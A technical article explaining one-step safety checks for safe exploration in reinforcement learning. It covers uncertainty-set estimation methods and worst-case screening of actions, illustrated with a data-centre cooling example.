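# One-Step Safety Checks for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning

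## Learning by trial when some trials do harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to control something by trying actions and observing the results. Some actions can do harm, such as making a robot fall or a server room overheat. Safe exploration is the problem of limiting such harm while the agent is still learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines it as minimising the harm that arises from the learning process itself. One approach is a one-step safety check. Before the agent acts, the controller predicts the worst state the action could lead to in the next step and excludes the action if that state would break a safety limit.

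At each step the agent observes a state, a description of the system it controls at that moment. In a server room, the state might be the sensors' temperature readings. The agent picks an action, such as a fan speed, and the system moves to a next state. This move is called a transition, and the rule that governs it, which may be partly random, is called the system's dynamics. With each transition the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result, such as the negative of the energy consumed. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent tries to find a policy that earns the highest expected total reward.

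An agent that does not know the dynamics can learn which actions are good only by exploring, which means taking some actions it has no reason to prefer. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random one with a small probability. A cooling controller that decides every five minutes and explores with probability 5 per cent would make about fourteen random choices a day. R-max treats untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that neither method is designed to avoid danger. In the physical world, a badly chosen action may destroy the agent or leave it stuck.

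### Turbines, helicopters and data centres

An early paper to use the term "safe exploration" was *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), from the engineering company Siemens. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues wanted agents to learn on real industrial plants, and used a gas turbine as their example. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. In a simplified simulation, their agent explored much of the state space without crossing the damage threshold. It used a learned estimate of each action's safety and a backup policy for retreating from unfamiliar states.

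A few years later, Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* listed three possible meanings of safety: being able to return to the starting point, keeping the expected reward above a minimum, or staying inside a set of safe states that a user specifies. They thought the third suited a robot helicopter, because experienced pilots can name the ranges of pitch, roll and speed from which it would land safely if its controls cut out. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave safe exploration its own section and called it arguably the most studied problem on its list. One of the remedies it describes contains the basic idea of the one-step check, which is to use a model of the system to predict whether an action would lead outside the safe states.

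Data-centre cooling gave researchers at Google a practical reason to build such checks. Cooling uses a great deal of energy, so reducing it saves money, but servers that overheat are expensive. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, asked how a controller could learn a model of the cooling system by experiment while keeping the cold-air temperature under its threshold. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, had the same application in mind. Cooling suits the problem because operators already express safety as limits on quantities they measure. Dalal and colleagues argued that heat and water also respond to control fast enough that changing one or a few actions can keep a temperature within its limit.

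Such checks were later used in real plants. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, its neural networks predicted the effects of possible actions, and the system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Over nine months, its improvement on the historical baseline for cooling efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 per cent, even though the designers had restricted it to a narrow operating range for safety. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a related controller that learned a linear model of a large commercial data centre through random but safe exploration, with little or no prior knowledge. The controller in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement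 Learning* (2022) predicted the constrained quantities separately for each candidate combination of settings. Even a coarse grid contains around ten million combinations before any restrictions are applied.

### Why penalties are not enough

Subtracting a large number from the reward whenever the temperature passes its limit can teach the agent to stay below it, but the penalty changes the agent's estimate of an action only after the agent has taken that action or a similar one. A single violation is seldom enough, because many learning algorithms work backwards from consequences. The first overheating lowers the estimated value of the state just before it, and later ones lower the values of the states before that. Dalal and colleagues argue more generally that an agent with no prior knowledge of its environment has to violate the constraints often enough for the bad effect to spread through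 its estimates.

In four simulated tasks, an agent had to steer a ball or a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. The researchers penalized the agent for being within a strip along each wall, so that the penalty came before a collision. They tested six strip widths, with ten runs of each. At every width, a significant share of the episodes (single attempts at the task from start to finish) ended in a violation, and the best width differed from task to task with no visible pattern. In the spaceship tasks, the penalty made things worse, and the agent never learned to reach the target reliably.

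Four small simulations with one algorithm from 2018 are not enough to show how many violations a better learner would need. But with any algorithm, an agent that learns from violations has to commit one first. A penalty strip reduces this problem, since an agent can learn from entering the strip, but an agent that hasn't yet learned can still go straight through. A simulator reduces it more, because violations there do no harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recommends simulated exploration for this reason, but concedes that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly.

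Penalising violations can also leave an agent unsafe after training, because an agent that maximises expected reward will risk a violation when the expected gain outweighs the expected penalty. If a violation loses 100 points and a risky shortcut gains 1, taking the shortcut raises expected reward whenever the chance of a violation is below 1 per cent. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, measured how trained policies behave under small and large penalties. Their simulated vehicles had to follow paths designed to lead outside the safe region, so that good tracking conflicted with safety.

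| Task and method | Episodes without a violation | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Lane-keeping, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Lane-keeping, method of Yun and colleagues | 100% | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor loop under a ceiling, low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Quadrotor loop under a ceiling, high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Quadrotor loop under a ceiling, method of Yun and colleagues | 100% | 0.59 m |

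A heavy penalty can evidently produce a safe but overly cautious policy. However, these episodes were run after training, so any violations the agents learned from had already happened.

### Three kinds of safety requirement

"Safe" has several meanings in this field, and a method that is safe in one sense may not be safe in another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives seven formal definitions, three of which matter here.

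The most popular kind limits the expected total cost. A cost function assigns a number to every step, say 1 if the room is too hot and 0 otherwise, and the average total over an episode must not exceed a threshold d:

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ d.

Another kind limits the probability of violation. The chance that the system enters an unsafe state at any time in the episode must not exceed some δ:

P(some state in the episode is unsafe) ≤ δ.

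The strictest kind is a safety specification, a condition that must hold at every step, such as "the temperature is at most 30 degrees".

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of any violation. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the limit on expected cost is one overheated step per episode. A policy that overheats the room for exactly one step in every episode meets the limit, and so does a policy that overheats it for the whole of one episode in a hundred and otherwise never. Yet the first policy commits a violation in 100 per cent of its episodes and the second in 1 per cent. The paper also notes that a well-chosen cost limit can imply a probability limit. This is because the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected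 number of violating steps. Holding that expected number to 0.01 therefore holds the probability to 1 per cent, but a 1 per cent limit on the probability does not guarantee an expected number that low.

If costs are never negative, a threshold of zero amounts to a ban on unsafe states. *SB-TRPO* (2025) objects that any positive threshold permits some violations. Someone then has to decide how many are acceptable. The paper reports that the level of violation needed for learning to progress varies greatly with the task, from well below 1 for respecting a speed limit to around 17 in the hardest navigation environments, which makes it hard to see such a number as a judgement about safety.

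It also matters whether a requirement applies only to the finished policy or to every policy tried during training. According to Mestres and colleagues, methods that optimise under an expected-cost limit generally do not guarantee that the limit holds throughout learning. If the initial policy is safe, their own method ensures with high probability that no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a margin that depends on the bias and sampling error of the estimates. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T rounds, every policy its algorithm runs during training satisfies the constraints. Both results concern policies, whose costs are averages over many possible episodes. A specification that must hold at every step requires checking each action before the agent takes it, which neither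 result does.

### The one-step check

Let S be the constraint set, which contains all states that meet the safety specification now, whatever happens afterwards. A model of the dynamics is a function f that gives the next state f(s, a) for a state s and an action a. The controller does not know the true model, but prior knowledge and the data so far leave only some models possible, and these make up the uncertainty set U. The one-step check permits action a in state s if

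f(s, a) lies in S for every model f in U.

If the true model belongs to U, the next state is certain to lie in S, because the safety check holds for every model in U. When U is estimated from noisy data, it can be shown to contain the true model only at some stated confidence, such as 95 per cent.

The models in U must cover every value that a random disturbance can take; otherwise, the check protects only the average next state. Lu and colleagues worked with Gaussian noise, which has no upper bound, so no action can pass a check against every possible noise value. Their one-step test therefore checks whether the expected next state stays within the limits for every linear model within a certain distance of the estimated one.

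The check has three parts. Estimation turns trial data into an uncertainty set of models. Worst-case prediction finds the next state nearest to violation, or furthest into it, that any model in the set predicts for a given action. Restriction then limits the agent to the actions that pass, called the permitted actions. The agent can explore these however it likes, even at random. Designs implement the parts differently. For example, the learned safety layer of Dalal and colleagues uses one fitted model instead of a set and replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that the model predicts to be safe.

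The check is myopic because it evaluates only the next state. A car moving too fast to stop before it hits a wall still meets the specification "not touching the wall", so an action that brings it to that state can pass. Lu and colleagues write that "unless our safety goals are fully myopic, one-step safety will not suffice". The definition omits whether the next state is recoverable, that is, whether some sequence of actions from there keeps the specification satisfied forever. Dalal and colleagues accept that this omission could make the goal unattainable for an arbitrary system. They argue that the physical systems they have in mind react quickly, so a limit set with some slack leaves time to correct course.

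### A small cooling example

Take a room whose state is a single number, its temperature x in degrees. The action is a cooling level u between 0 and 4. In each step the servers warm the room by 2 degrees, the cooling removes b·u degrees, and a disturbance w, such as a change in server load, adds or removes up to a tenth of a degree:

next temperature = x + 2 − b·u + w.

The safety specification is a temperature of at most 30. The strength of the cooling, b, is known only to lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The uncertainty set contains one model for every combination of b in that range and w between −0.1 and 0.1.

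Suppose the room is at 29 degrees. For any cooling level, the worst case combines the weakest cooling (b = 0.5) with the largest upward disturbance (w = 0.1). The worst next temperature is then 29 + 2 − 0.5u + 0.1, or 31.1 − 0.5u. For this to be no more than 30, u must be at least 1.1/0.5 = 2.2, so the permitted actions are the cooling levels from 2.2 to 4. With the disturbance at its worst, four choices of u lead to these temperatures:

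| Cooling level u | If b = 0.5 | If b = 1 | If b = 1.5 | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | 30.1 | 29.6 | No |
| 1.5 | 30.35 | 29.6 | 28.85 | No |
| 2.2 | 30.0 | 28.9 | 27.8 | Yes |
| 4 | 29.1 | 27.1 | 25.1 | Yes |

The check excludes a level of 1.5, which would be safe for most values of b, because the room would overheat under the weakest cooling consistent with the evidence. A controller that knew b was 1 would need a level of only 1.1, half of what the check requires. When the room is at 27.9 degrees or below, the next temperature stays within the limit even without cooling, so every action passes the check and the agent can experiment freely.

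Suppose b could also be 0, meaning that cooling might have no effect. From 29 degrees, the worst possible next temperature would then be 31.1 at every cooling level, so no action would pass the safety check. The example works only because the controller starts the first trial with the information that each unit of cooling removes at least half a degree.

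## Estimating what actions do from a few trials

At the start of the cooling example, the controller knew only that b, the number of degrees each unit of cooling removes, lay between 0.5 and 1.5. At 29 degrees it therefore had to cool at level 2.2 or higher. Suppose it chooses exactly 2.2 and the next temperature is 29.02. Without cooling or a disturbance the room would have reached 31 degrees, so the cooling and the disturbance together removed 1.98 degrees. The disturbance can account for at most 0.1 degrees in either direction, so the cooling must have removed between 1.88 and 2.08 degrees. Dividing by 2.2 puts b between 0.855 and 0.945.

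One trial has narrowed the range of b from a width of 1 to about 0.09. The weakest cooling still possible removes 0.855 degrees per unit, so the lowest permitted level at 29 degrees falls from 2.2 to 1.1/0.855, or about 1.29. If b is really 0.9, the lowest safe level is 1.22, so uncertainty about b now adds little to the required cooling.

The trial was so informative because b was the only unknown constant and the disturbance was small. Most systems have more unknowns, and researchers have several other ways to build an uncertainty set from trials. Each depends on an assumption that the trials cannot fully confirm. If that assumption is wrong, the true model may lie outside the set, in which case the one-step check guarantees nothing.

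### Keeping every model that fits the data

Control engineers call the calculation above set membership estimation and have used it for decades. It takes recorded transitions and a bound on the disturbance, and it keeps every model that could have produced all of them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, study it for linear systems, in which the next state is a matrix θ times the current state and action, plus a disturbance. If zₜ stands for the state and action at step t, and W for the set of possible disturbances, the uncertainty set is

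U = all θ for which xₜ₊₁ − θzₜ lies in W at every recorded step t.

A new transition can remove models from this set but never add any. Suppose the controller next tries full cooling, level 4, at 29.02 degrees, and the room drops to 27.36. That trial alone puts b between 0.89 and 0.94, which lies inside the first range. Stronger actions narrow the range of b more in this example, because a trial at level u limits b to a range 0.2/u wide. The range is 0.05 wide at level 4 and 0.4 wide at level 0.5, and a trial without cooling does not narrow b at all.

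The set is certain to contain the true model if the system is linear and every disturbance, random or not, stays within W. Li and colleagues argue that such bounds are reasonable in many safety-critical applications, for example on wind gusts acting on a drone or outside heat entering a building.

However, a bound that is too small is dangerous. Suppose b is really 0.8 and an unexpectedly large disturbance of −0.22 produced the first reading of 29.02. The controller would make the same calculation as before, exclude the true value of b, and permit a cooling level of 1.29 at 29 degrees. A disturbance of 0.1, well within the range it expects, would then take the room to 30.07. Later trials may expose the mistake by leaving no value of b that fits them all, but the room could overheat first.

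Engineers could choose a generous bound instead, but their estimate of b would be less precise. If the controller allows for disturbances of up to 0.3 when the real ones never exceed 0.1, the range of possible values for b can never become narrower than 0.1, however many trials it runs at full cooling. With the exact bound, the range shrinks towards a single value because the most extreme disturbances rule out the most values of b. When the largest possible upward disturbance occurs, the room ends up as warm as the true b allows. A weaker b could explain that reading with a smaller disturbance, but any stronger b would need a disturbance larger than the exact bound allows, so the controller can rule it out.

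This is also why the method can learn quickly. Li and colleagues proved that, for several common kinds of bounded noise, the width of the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T after T transitions. The error bound for least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, shrinks more slowly, as 1/√T. In the cooling room, with disturbances spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, about 100 trials at level 2.2 would narrow b to a range about 0.002 wide, compared with about 0.010 for a 95 per cent interval from least squares.

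Set membership's advantage over least squares may disappear in larger systems. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error bound grows with n₁^1.5 · (n₁ + n₂)², where n₁ is the number of state variables and n₂ the number of controls, while the bound for least squares grows with √(n₁ + n₂). Going from one state variable and one control to five and two multiplies the first factor by about 137 and the second by less than 2. When no tight disturbance bound is known, Li and colleagues offer a variant that learns a cautious one from the data. It keeps the 1/T rate, but its error bound is larger by a further factor of √n₁.

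### Least squares and a ball of models

Under unbounded Gaussian noise, every model is consistent with every transition, so set membership excludes nothing. Lu and colleagues therefore used least squares. They fitted the linear model that minimises the squared prediction errors, then drew a ball around it. The ball includes every model whose coefficients differ from the fitted ones by at most ε, where the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. With probability at least 1 − α, it contains the true model if

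ε = σ · √( d·q / (n·λ) ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the number of state variables, and n is the number of recorded transitions. The number q is the value that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom for each state variable and each control stays below with probability 1 − α/d, and λ measures how varied the trials were.

Lu and colleagues tested their method on a model of data-centre cooling with five state variables, two controls (fan speed and water flow) and 30-second steps. For a system of that size and 95 per cent confidence, q is about 18.5 and ε is about 9.6σ/√(nλ). If λ is 1, reducing ε to a tenth of σ takes around 9,200 transitions, or a little over three days of operation. Halving that error would take four times as long, because ε shrinks with the square root of n.

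λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix, which is computed by multiplying each recorded vector of state and action values by its own transpose and averaging the results over all trials. It equals the average squared component of the recorded vectors along the direction where that average is smallest. If the vectors have no component in some direction, λ is zero and ε is infinite.

Repeating one action reveals little about what other actions do, as the cooling room shows. Suppose the controller knows neither b nor c, the number of degrees by which the servers warm the room in each step, and it always cools at 2.2. No number of trials will tell it more than the value of c − 2.2b, which is about 0.02. The pairs c = 2 and b = 0.9, c = 1.12 and b = 0.5, and c = 3.32 and b = 1.5 all fit that value, but at level 1 they predict that the room will warm by 1.1, 0.62 and 1.82 degrees respectively.

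Varying the action solves this, and wide variation works much better than narrow. If the controller alternates between levels 2.1 and 2.3, λ is about 0.0017 for these two unknowns. If it alternates between 1.2 and 3.2, λ is about 0.15, and the same precision takes only about 1/87 as many trials. This is a problem for safe exploration because the nominal safe action is the safest one to repeat, but repeating it does not separate the effects of the controls from everything else. Lu and colleagues require the actions to vary enough, a condition called persistence of excitation. Independent random actions meet this condition, and the controller can draw them from whatever range it has found to be safe.

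The formula is least reliable when trials are few, because it assumes that the errors in the fitted coefficients are Gaussian, which is exactly true only in the limit of infinite data. Lu and colleagues also estimate the data matrix and σ from the trials, and for simplicity treat the estimate of σ as the true value. They suggest estimating σ by running the nominal safe action for a long period, and note that a high-probability upper bound on σ could replace the estimate. The ball is larger than necessary in well-explored directions, because it allows as much error there as in the least explored direction. The ellipsoid from which Lu and colleagues derive the ball is narrower in directions with more data.

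More data does not remove the error caused by assuming linearity. If a fan's effect levels off at high speed, no linear model is correct, but the confidence ball still shrinks around the best straight-line fit. Eventually the ball contains only models that overestimate what the fan can do at full speed.

### Gaussian processes and smoothness

For systems that are not linear, many researchers use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. From the recorded transitions it produces a predicted effect μ(s, a) for every state and action, and a standard deviation σ(s, a) that is small near past trials and large far from them. The uncertainty set then contains every function that stays within

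μ(s, a) ± β·σ(s, a)

for all states and actions. If the system has several state variables, each gets its own interval. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, applied this to the errors of a known physical model, so that the controller had to learn only what the physics left out.

A Gaussian process generalises from one action to another using a kernel, a function that sets how similar the effects of two actions should be. Suppose the number of degrees removed is an unknown function of the cooling level, with a typical size of 1 degree and measurement noise of 0.1 degrees. The designer chooses a standard kernel under which effects stay similar over a distance of about one unit of cooling. After one trial at level 2.2, the standard deviation is 0.10 degrees at that level, 0.48 at level 2.7 and 0.99 at level 0.2,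 where the controller has learned almost nothing. If the designer sets the distance to two units instead, the standard deviation at level 2.7 falls to 0.26 with the same data, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the designer's assumption.

To turn these intervals into a guarantee, one must also limit how large and how rough the unknown function can be. The usual measure is its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a collection of functions built by adding up copies of the kernel with different weights. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the norm is at most a known number B, and use the multiplier

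β = B + 4r·√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where r describes the size of the measurement noise and γ, which grows with the number of trials, measures how much the trials could reveal about functions of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function then stays inside the intervals everywhere and after any number of trials.

In their experiment, though, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 because they found the theoretical intervals too conservative for efficient learning. They say that with this setting, the stated confidence applies to each state separately, not to all states together. Their simulated pendulum never fell while the controller learned, even though their initial physical model had the wrong mass and no friction. That is encouraging, but one pendulum is weak evidence that the intervals hold everywhere.

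Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examined this shortcut in a related problem, tuning a controller's parameters when some settings are dangerous. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt, a popular family of algorithms for this task, replaced the proven multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually 2. Their simulations show that the true function can leave the resulting intervals by a significant margin, even in fairly benign settings. Researchers now have a valid multiplier that is easy to compute and gives intervals only slightly wider than the usual ones.

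The norm bound B is harder to fix. According to Fiedler and colleagues, engineers currently cannot derive it from what they typically know about a plant, and setting it too low led to significant safety violations in simulation. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), which reports the full experiments, calls the assumption of a known bound a central obstacle to real-world use. An engineer may know a limit on how much heat a fan can remove, but it is much less obvious how to convert that limit into a bound on an RKHS norm.

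### Limits on how fast effects can change

A Lipschitz bound expresses smoothness more simply, by limiting how much the results of similar actions in similar states can differ. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues use two such bounds, with constants Lₛ and Lₐ, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019). If two states are a distance D apart, the same action leads to next states at most Lₛ·D apart. If two actions are a distance D apart, taking them in the same state leads to next states at most Lₐ·D apart.

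Each recorded transition then limits the result of every other action. If action a′ in state s′ led to s″, the result of action a in state s lies within

Lₛ · distance(s, s′) + Lₐ · distance(a, a′)

of s″. Around every observed next state there is a ball of this radius, and the possible results are the states that lie in all the balls at once.

Suppose for now that the cooling room has no disturbances. Lₐ can be 1.5, because one unit of cooling never changes the next temperature by more than 1.5 degrees. The first trial, at 29 degrees and level 2.2, gave 29.02. Level 1.5 is 0.7 units away, so its next temperature lies within 1.05 degrees of 29.02. It could be as high as 30.07, so the action fails the check. Level 1.6 could give at most 29.92, so it passes. If the controller tries level 1.6 at 29 degrees and observes 29.56, the result of level 1.5 must also lie within 0.15 degrees of 29.56.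 Its highest possible value falls to 29.71, so level 1.5 now passes.

If disturbances can reach 0.1, the controller must allow for one in the old trial and another in the new one. After the first trial alone, the lowest permitted cooling level would be 1.68, compared with 1.29 under the linear model, in which the cooling effect is proportional to the cooling level. A Lipschitz bound assumes less than a linear model, so the controller needs more caution or more trials.

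The method of Bıyık and colleagues guarantees its results with certainty, not just with some probability, but only if the system has no random disturbances and the constants are large enough. They assume that someone has already estimated the constants. Too large a value slows learning but keeps the guarantee, whereas too small a value can exclude the true result. No constant is large enough to cover a sudden jump, such as when a pump cuts out above a certain pressure. The method also needs a trial fairly close to each action it judges. Testing every combination of ten values per state variable and control takes 100 trials if there are two of them in total, but ten million if there are seven.

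Fiedler and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their algorithm uses a Gaussian process to decide which settings are worth trying, but its safety depends only on a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise. A poor choice of β therefore makes learning less efficient but not unsafe. They argue that engineers can often get a Lipschitz constant from physics or an accurate simulation.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as difficult as estimating an RKHS norm, and proposes deliberately overestimating the norm from data instead. The objection is fair when data are all we have. Even noise-free measurements show only the steepest change between the points tried, and the function may be steeper elsewhere. But a Lipschitz constant, unlike an RKHS norm, has units an engineer can reason about, such as degrees per unit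 of cooling, which seems a good reason to prefer it where the physics is well understood.

### Checking a finite number of possible models

A Gaussian process allows infinitely many functions for the unknown dynamics. When a controller predicts only one step ahead, it can simply use the interval around each prediction. Over several steps, widening the interval at every step treats the dynamics as if they could change from one step to the next, which makes the predictions too pessimistic. One alternative is to draw a limited number of complete functions from the process, simulate each one, and require safety under all of them.

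The true function will almost certainly not be among the samples, so Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, asked how many samples are needed for at least one to lie within a small distance of the true function everywhere. They need only a known limit on the true function's RKHS norm, whereas older "scenario" methods assume that the function comes from the same distribution as the samples.

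Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of this result. If p is a lower limit on the chance that one sample lies within a distance ζ of the truth, then

M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples include at least one that close, with probability at least 1 − δ. They show that one can take p = exp(−d·(B²/2 + φ)), where d is the number of state variables, B the norm bound and φ a number that rises as ζ gets smaller. Suppose B is 2, φ is 3 and δ is 5 per cent. With one state variable, 444 samples are enough. With four, the formula requires about 1.5 billion.

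A one-step check could use such samples by shrinking the constraint set by ζ plus the largest possible disturbance. It would permit an action only if every sampled model predicts a next state inside the smaller set. At least one sampled model is within ζ of the true dynamics, so the real next state would meet the specification. Prajapat and colleagues apply the same idea several steps ahead, with extra margins for growing errors.

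Vignola and colleagues apply it to whole policies. Before each episode, their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost stays below the limit by a margin under every sampled model. The policy must also visit states where the model is uncertain enough to be worth learning about. After the episode, the algorithm updates the Gaussian process and clips the sampled functions to its new intervals.

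They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm runs meets the cost limit. The proof requires Gaussian noise, a suitable kernel, a valid norm bound and enough samples. It also requires at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, under every model that was possible at the start. Like the nominal safe action of Lu and colleagues, this policy gives the agent a safe first trial.

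The guarantee covers only the expected total cost of an episode. It does not cover specifications that must hold at every step, which Vignola and colleagues leave to future work. The safety margin they need can also be very large. It equals ζ·√d·T²·C/s, where T is the number of steps in an episode, C the highest possible cost of a step and s the standard deviation of the noise. For 100 steps, one state variable, costs of at most 1 and noise of 0.1, the margin is 100,000 times ζ. To keep it to 1, at least one sample would have to match the true dynamics to within 0.00001 everywhere.

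Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian-process experiments to match the computation used by an earlier method. In the main experiments, they drew a fresh sample at each step, a shortcut that their proof does not cover. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm stayed within its safety limits throughout training, whereas a version that checked only the average prediction did not. These results support checking several models instead of one, but they do not test the theorem because the experiments did not meet its conditions.

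For larger problems, an ensemble of neural networks replaced the Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. The networks learn from the same data but make different predictions, and the spread between them measures uncertainty. Vignola and colleagues used five networks to control a remote-controlled race car, after first using a safe but mediocre policy to collect 25,000 transitions, or about seven minutes of driving at 60 control steps per second. Over 75 further episodes, repeated three times, the car improved and stayed within a limit that allowed light contact with the obstacles. Relying on the networks' average prediction led to higher penalties.

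Vignola and colleagues describe the ensemble version as a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems". The five networks can all be wrong in the same direction, especially about actions unlike any in the data, and their agreement could then be mistaken for certainty. An ensemble therefore provides a set of plausible models, but the probability that the true model lies within the range of their predictions is unknown.

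### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Effect of more variables | What the bound depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set membership, linear model | Error falls as about 1/T if the noise bound is tight | Error bound grows quickly | Linearity and a valid noise bound |
| Least squares, linear model | Error falls as 1/√n if actions vary | Error bound grows slowly | Linearity, Gaussian noise and many trials |
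| Gaussian process | Trials near the actions in question; fewer if the kernel assumes more smoothness | More trials needed to cover the space | A suitable kernel and valid norm bound |
| Lipschitz bound | Trials near the actions in question | Trials needed grow exponentially | Valid constants and a noise bound |
| Sampled Gaussian-process models | As for a Gaussian process | Samples needed grow exponentially | As for a Gaussian process, plus enough samples |
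| Neural ensemble | 25,000 transitions before the race-car trials | Worked with 45 input values | No proven bound |

For a small plant that behaves almost linearly, set membership with a generous noise bound is probably the best choice when trials are few. It does not rely on large-sample statistics, and engineers can check its main assumption against disturbance records. Least squares becomes a better option as data accumulate or when the noise has no sensible bound. If the system is clearly nonlinear but has only a few variables, a Lipschitz bound is easier to justify than a bound on the RKHS norm.

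None of these is practical for a robot with dozens of inputs and little known structure, so researchers use ensembles. Designers can sometimes avoid that choice by using physical knowledge to reduce what the controller has to learn. The cooling controller learned most of what it needed from one trial because its designers had already built in how fast the servers warm the room and the fact that the cooling effect is proportional to the cooling level.

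## Computing the worst next state and screening actions

A short formula gives the exact worst case for an action's next state across the ball of linear models that least squares produces. The ball contains infinitely many models, so the controller cannot try them one by one.

### The worst case in a ball of linear models

For a state variable with a limit, such as the cold-air temperature, the fitted linear model predicts a next value of θ·z, where z is the vector of current state and control values and θ is the vector of that variable's coefficients.

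The true coefficients are θ + e for some unknown error e, so the expected next value is θ·z + e·z. Every model in the ball has an error e of length at most ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, e·z is at most the length of e times the length of z, and it equals that product when e points in the same direction as z. The worst expected next value is therefore

θ·z + ε‖z‖,

where ‖z‖, the length of z, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The action passes if this value is no higher than the limit. If several variables have limits, the controller repeats the calculation for each.

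Suppose the model predicts 0.8, the vector has length 2 and the limit is 1. With ε = 0.05, the worst value is 0.8 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.9, so the action passes. With ε = 0.15, it is 1.1, so the action fails. The worst value equals the limit when ε = 0.1.

Lu and colleagues set up this problem correctly but misplace a bracket in the answer, printing it as ε(‖z‖ + θ·z), which multiplies the prediction θ·z by ε too. If the model were known exactly, ε would be 0 and this formula would give a worst next value of 0 for every action, however dangerous. In the example it gives 0.14 and 0.42, so the action would pass both times.

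The correct formula still has the ball's weakness, because the margin ε‖z‖ grows with the size of the state and control values, regardless of how often the controller has tried them. For example, if the warming c and the cooling strength b of the cooling room are both unknown, and the controller has run 100 trials alternating between levels 2.1 and 2.3 with Gaussian noise of 0.05 degrees, then ε is about 0.30 at 95 per cent confidence. The margin is 0.72 degrees at level 2.2, between the two levels tried, but only 0.42 degrees at level 1, far below both.

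The ellipsoid from which Lu and colleagues derive the ball avoids this. Its worst case also has a formula,

θ·z + σ·√( q · zᵀQ⁻¹z / n ),

where Q is the data matrix and σ, q and n are the noise, the chi-squared value and the number of trials, as before. In the same example the margin is 0.012 degrees at level 2.2 and 0.15 at level 1. The calculation is hardly more expensive, so there seems little reason to use the ball for a one-step check.

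### Finite sets and bounded disturbances

If the uncertainty set contains a finite number of models, the controller computes the next state under each and keeps the worst. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method of this kind by Fulton and Platzer. The designers supply several candidate models, and the safety guarantee holds as long as at least one is correct at all times. A monitor compares the models with observed transitions to find which are wrong.

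Some systems have a finite number of states and move between them at random, and the controller may know only a range for each transition probability. In the worst case, harmful next states are as likely as the ranges allow. In an example from *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10 and 30 per cent, and the application's limit is 20 per cent. A worst-case check uses the upper end of the range and blocks the action, while an optimistic check uses the lower end and allows it.

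To account for a bounded disturbance, the check adds the disturbance's largest harmful value to the prediction. In the numerical example, a disturbance of up to 0.05 raises the worst value from 0.9 to 0.95, and the action still passes. When a limit combines several variables, the worst case also depends on how their disturbances are related. Suppose the sum of two sensor readings must not exceed 1, and the model predicts 0.4 and 0.3. If each reading can be off by up to 0.1 independently, the worst sum is 0.9, but if a single disturbance always raises one reading by as much as it lowers the other, the sum stays at 0.7.

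Krasowski and colleagues handle both cases with one test. They describe the possible next states by a centre c and a matrix G, each column of which is one independent disturbance at full strength. If the safe states are those with Cx ≤ h, an action passes when

Cc + |CG|·1 ≤ h.

For each limit, |CG|·1 sums the absolute effects of all the disturbances. Opposing effects of a single disturbance cancel, but different disturbances always combine in the most harmful way.

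### Safe on average or safe with high probability

Under unbounded Gaussian noise, the formula θ·z + ε‖z‖ tests only whether the expected next state meets the limits, a condition Lu and colleagues call safety in expectation. They also define a stronger requirement, that the actual next state meets the limits with probability at least 1 − γ.

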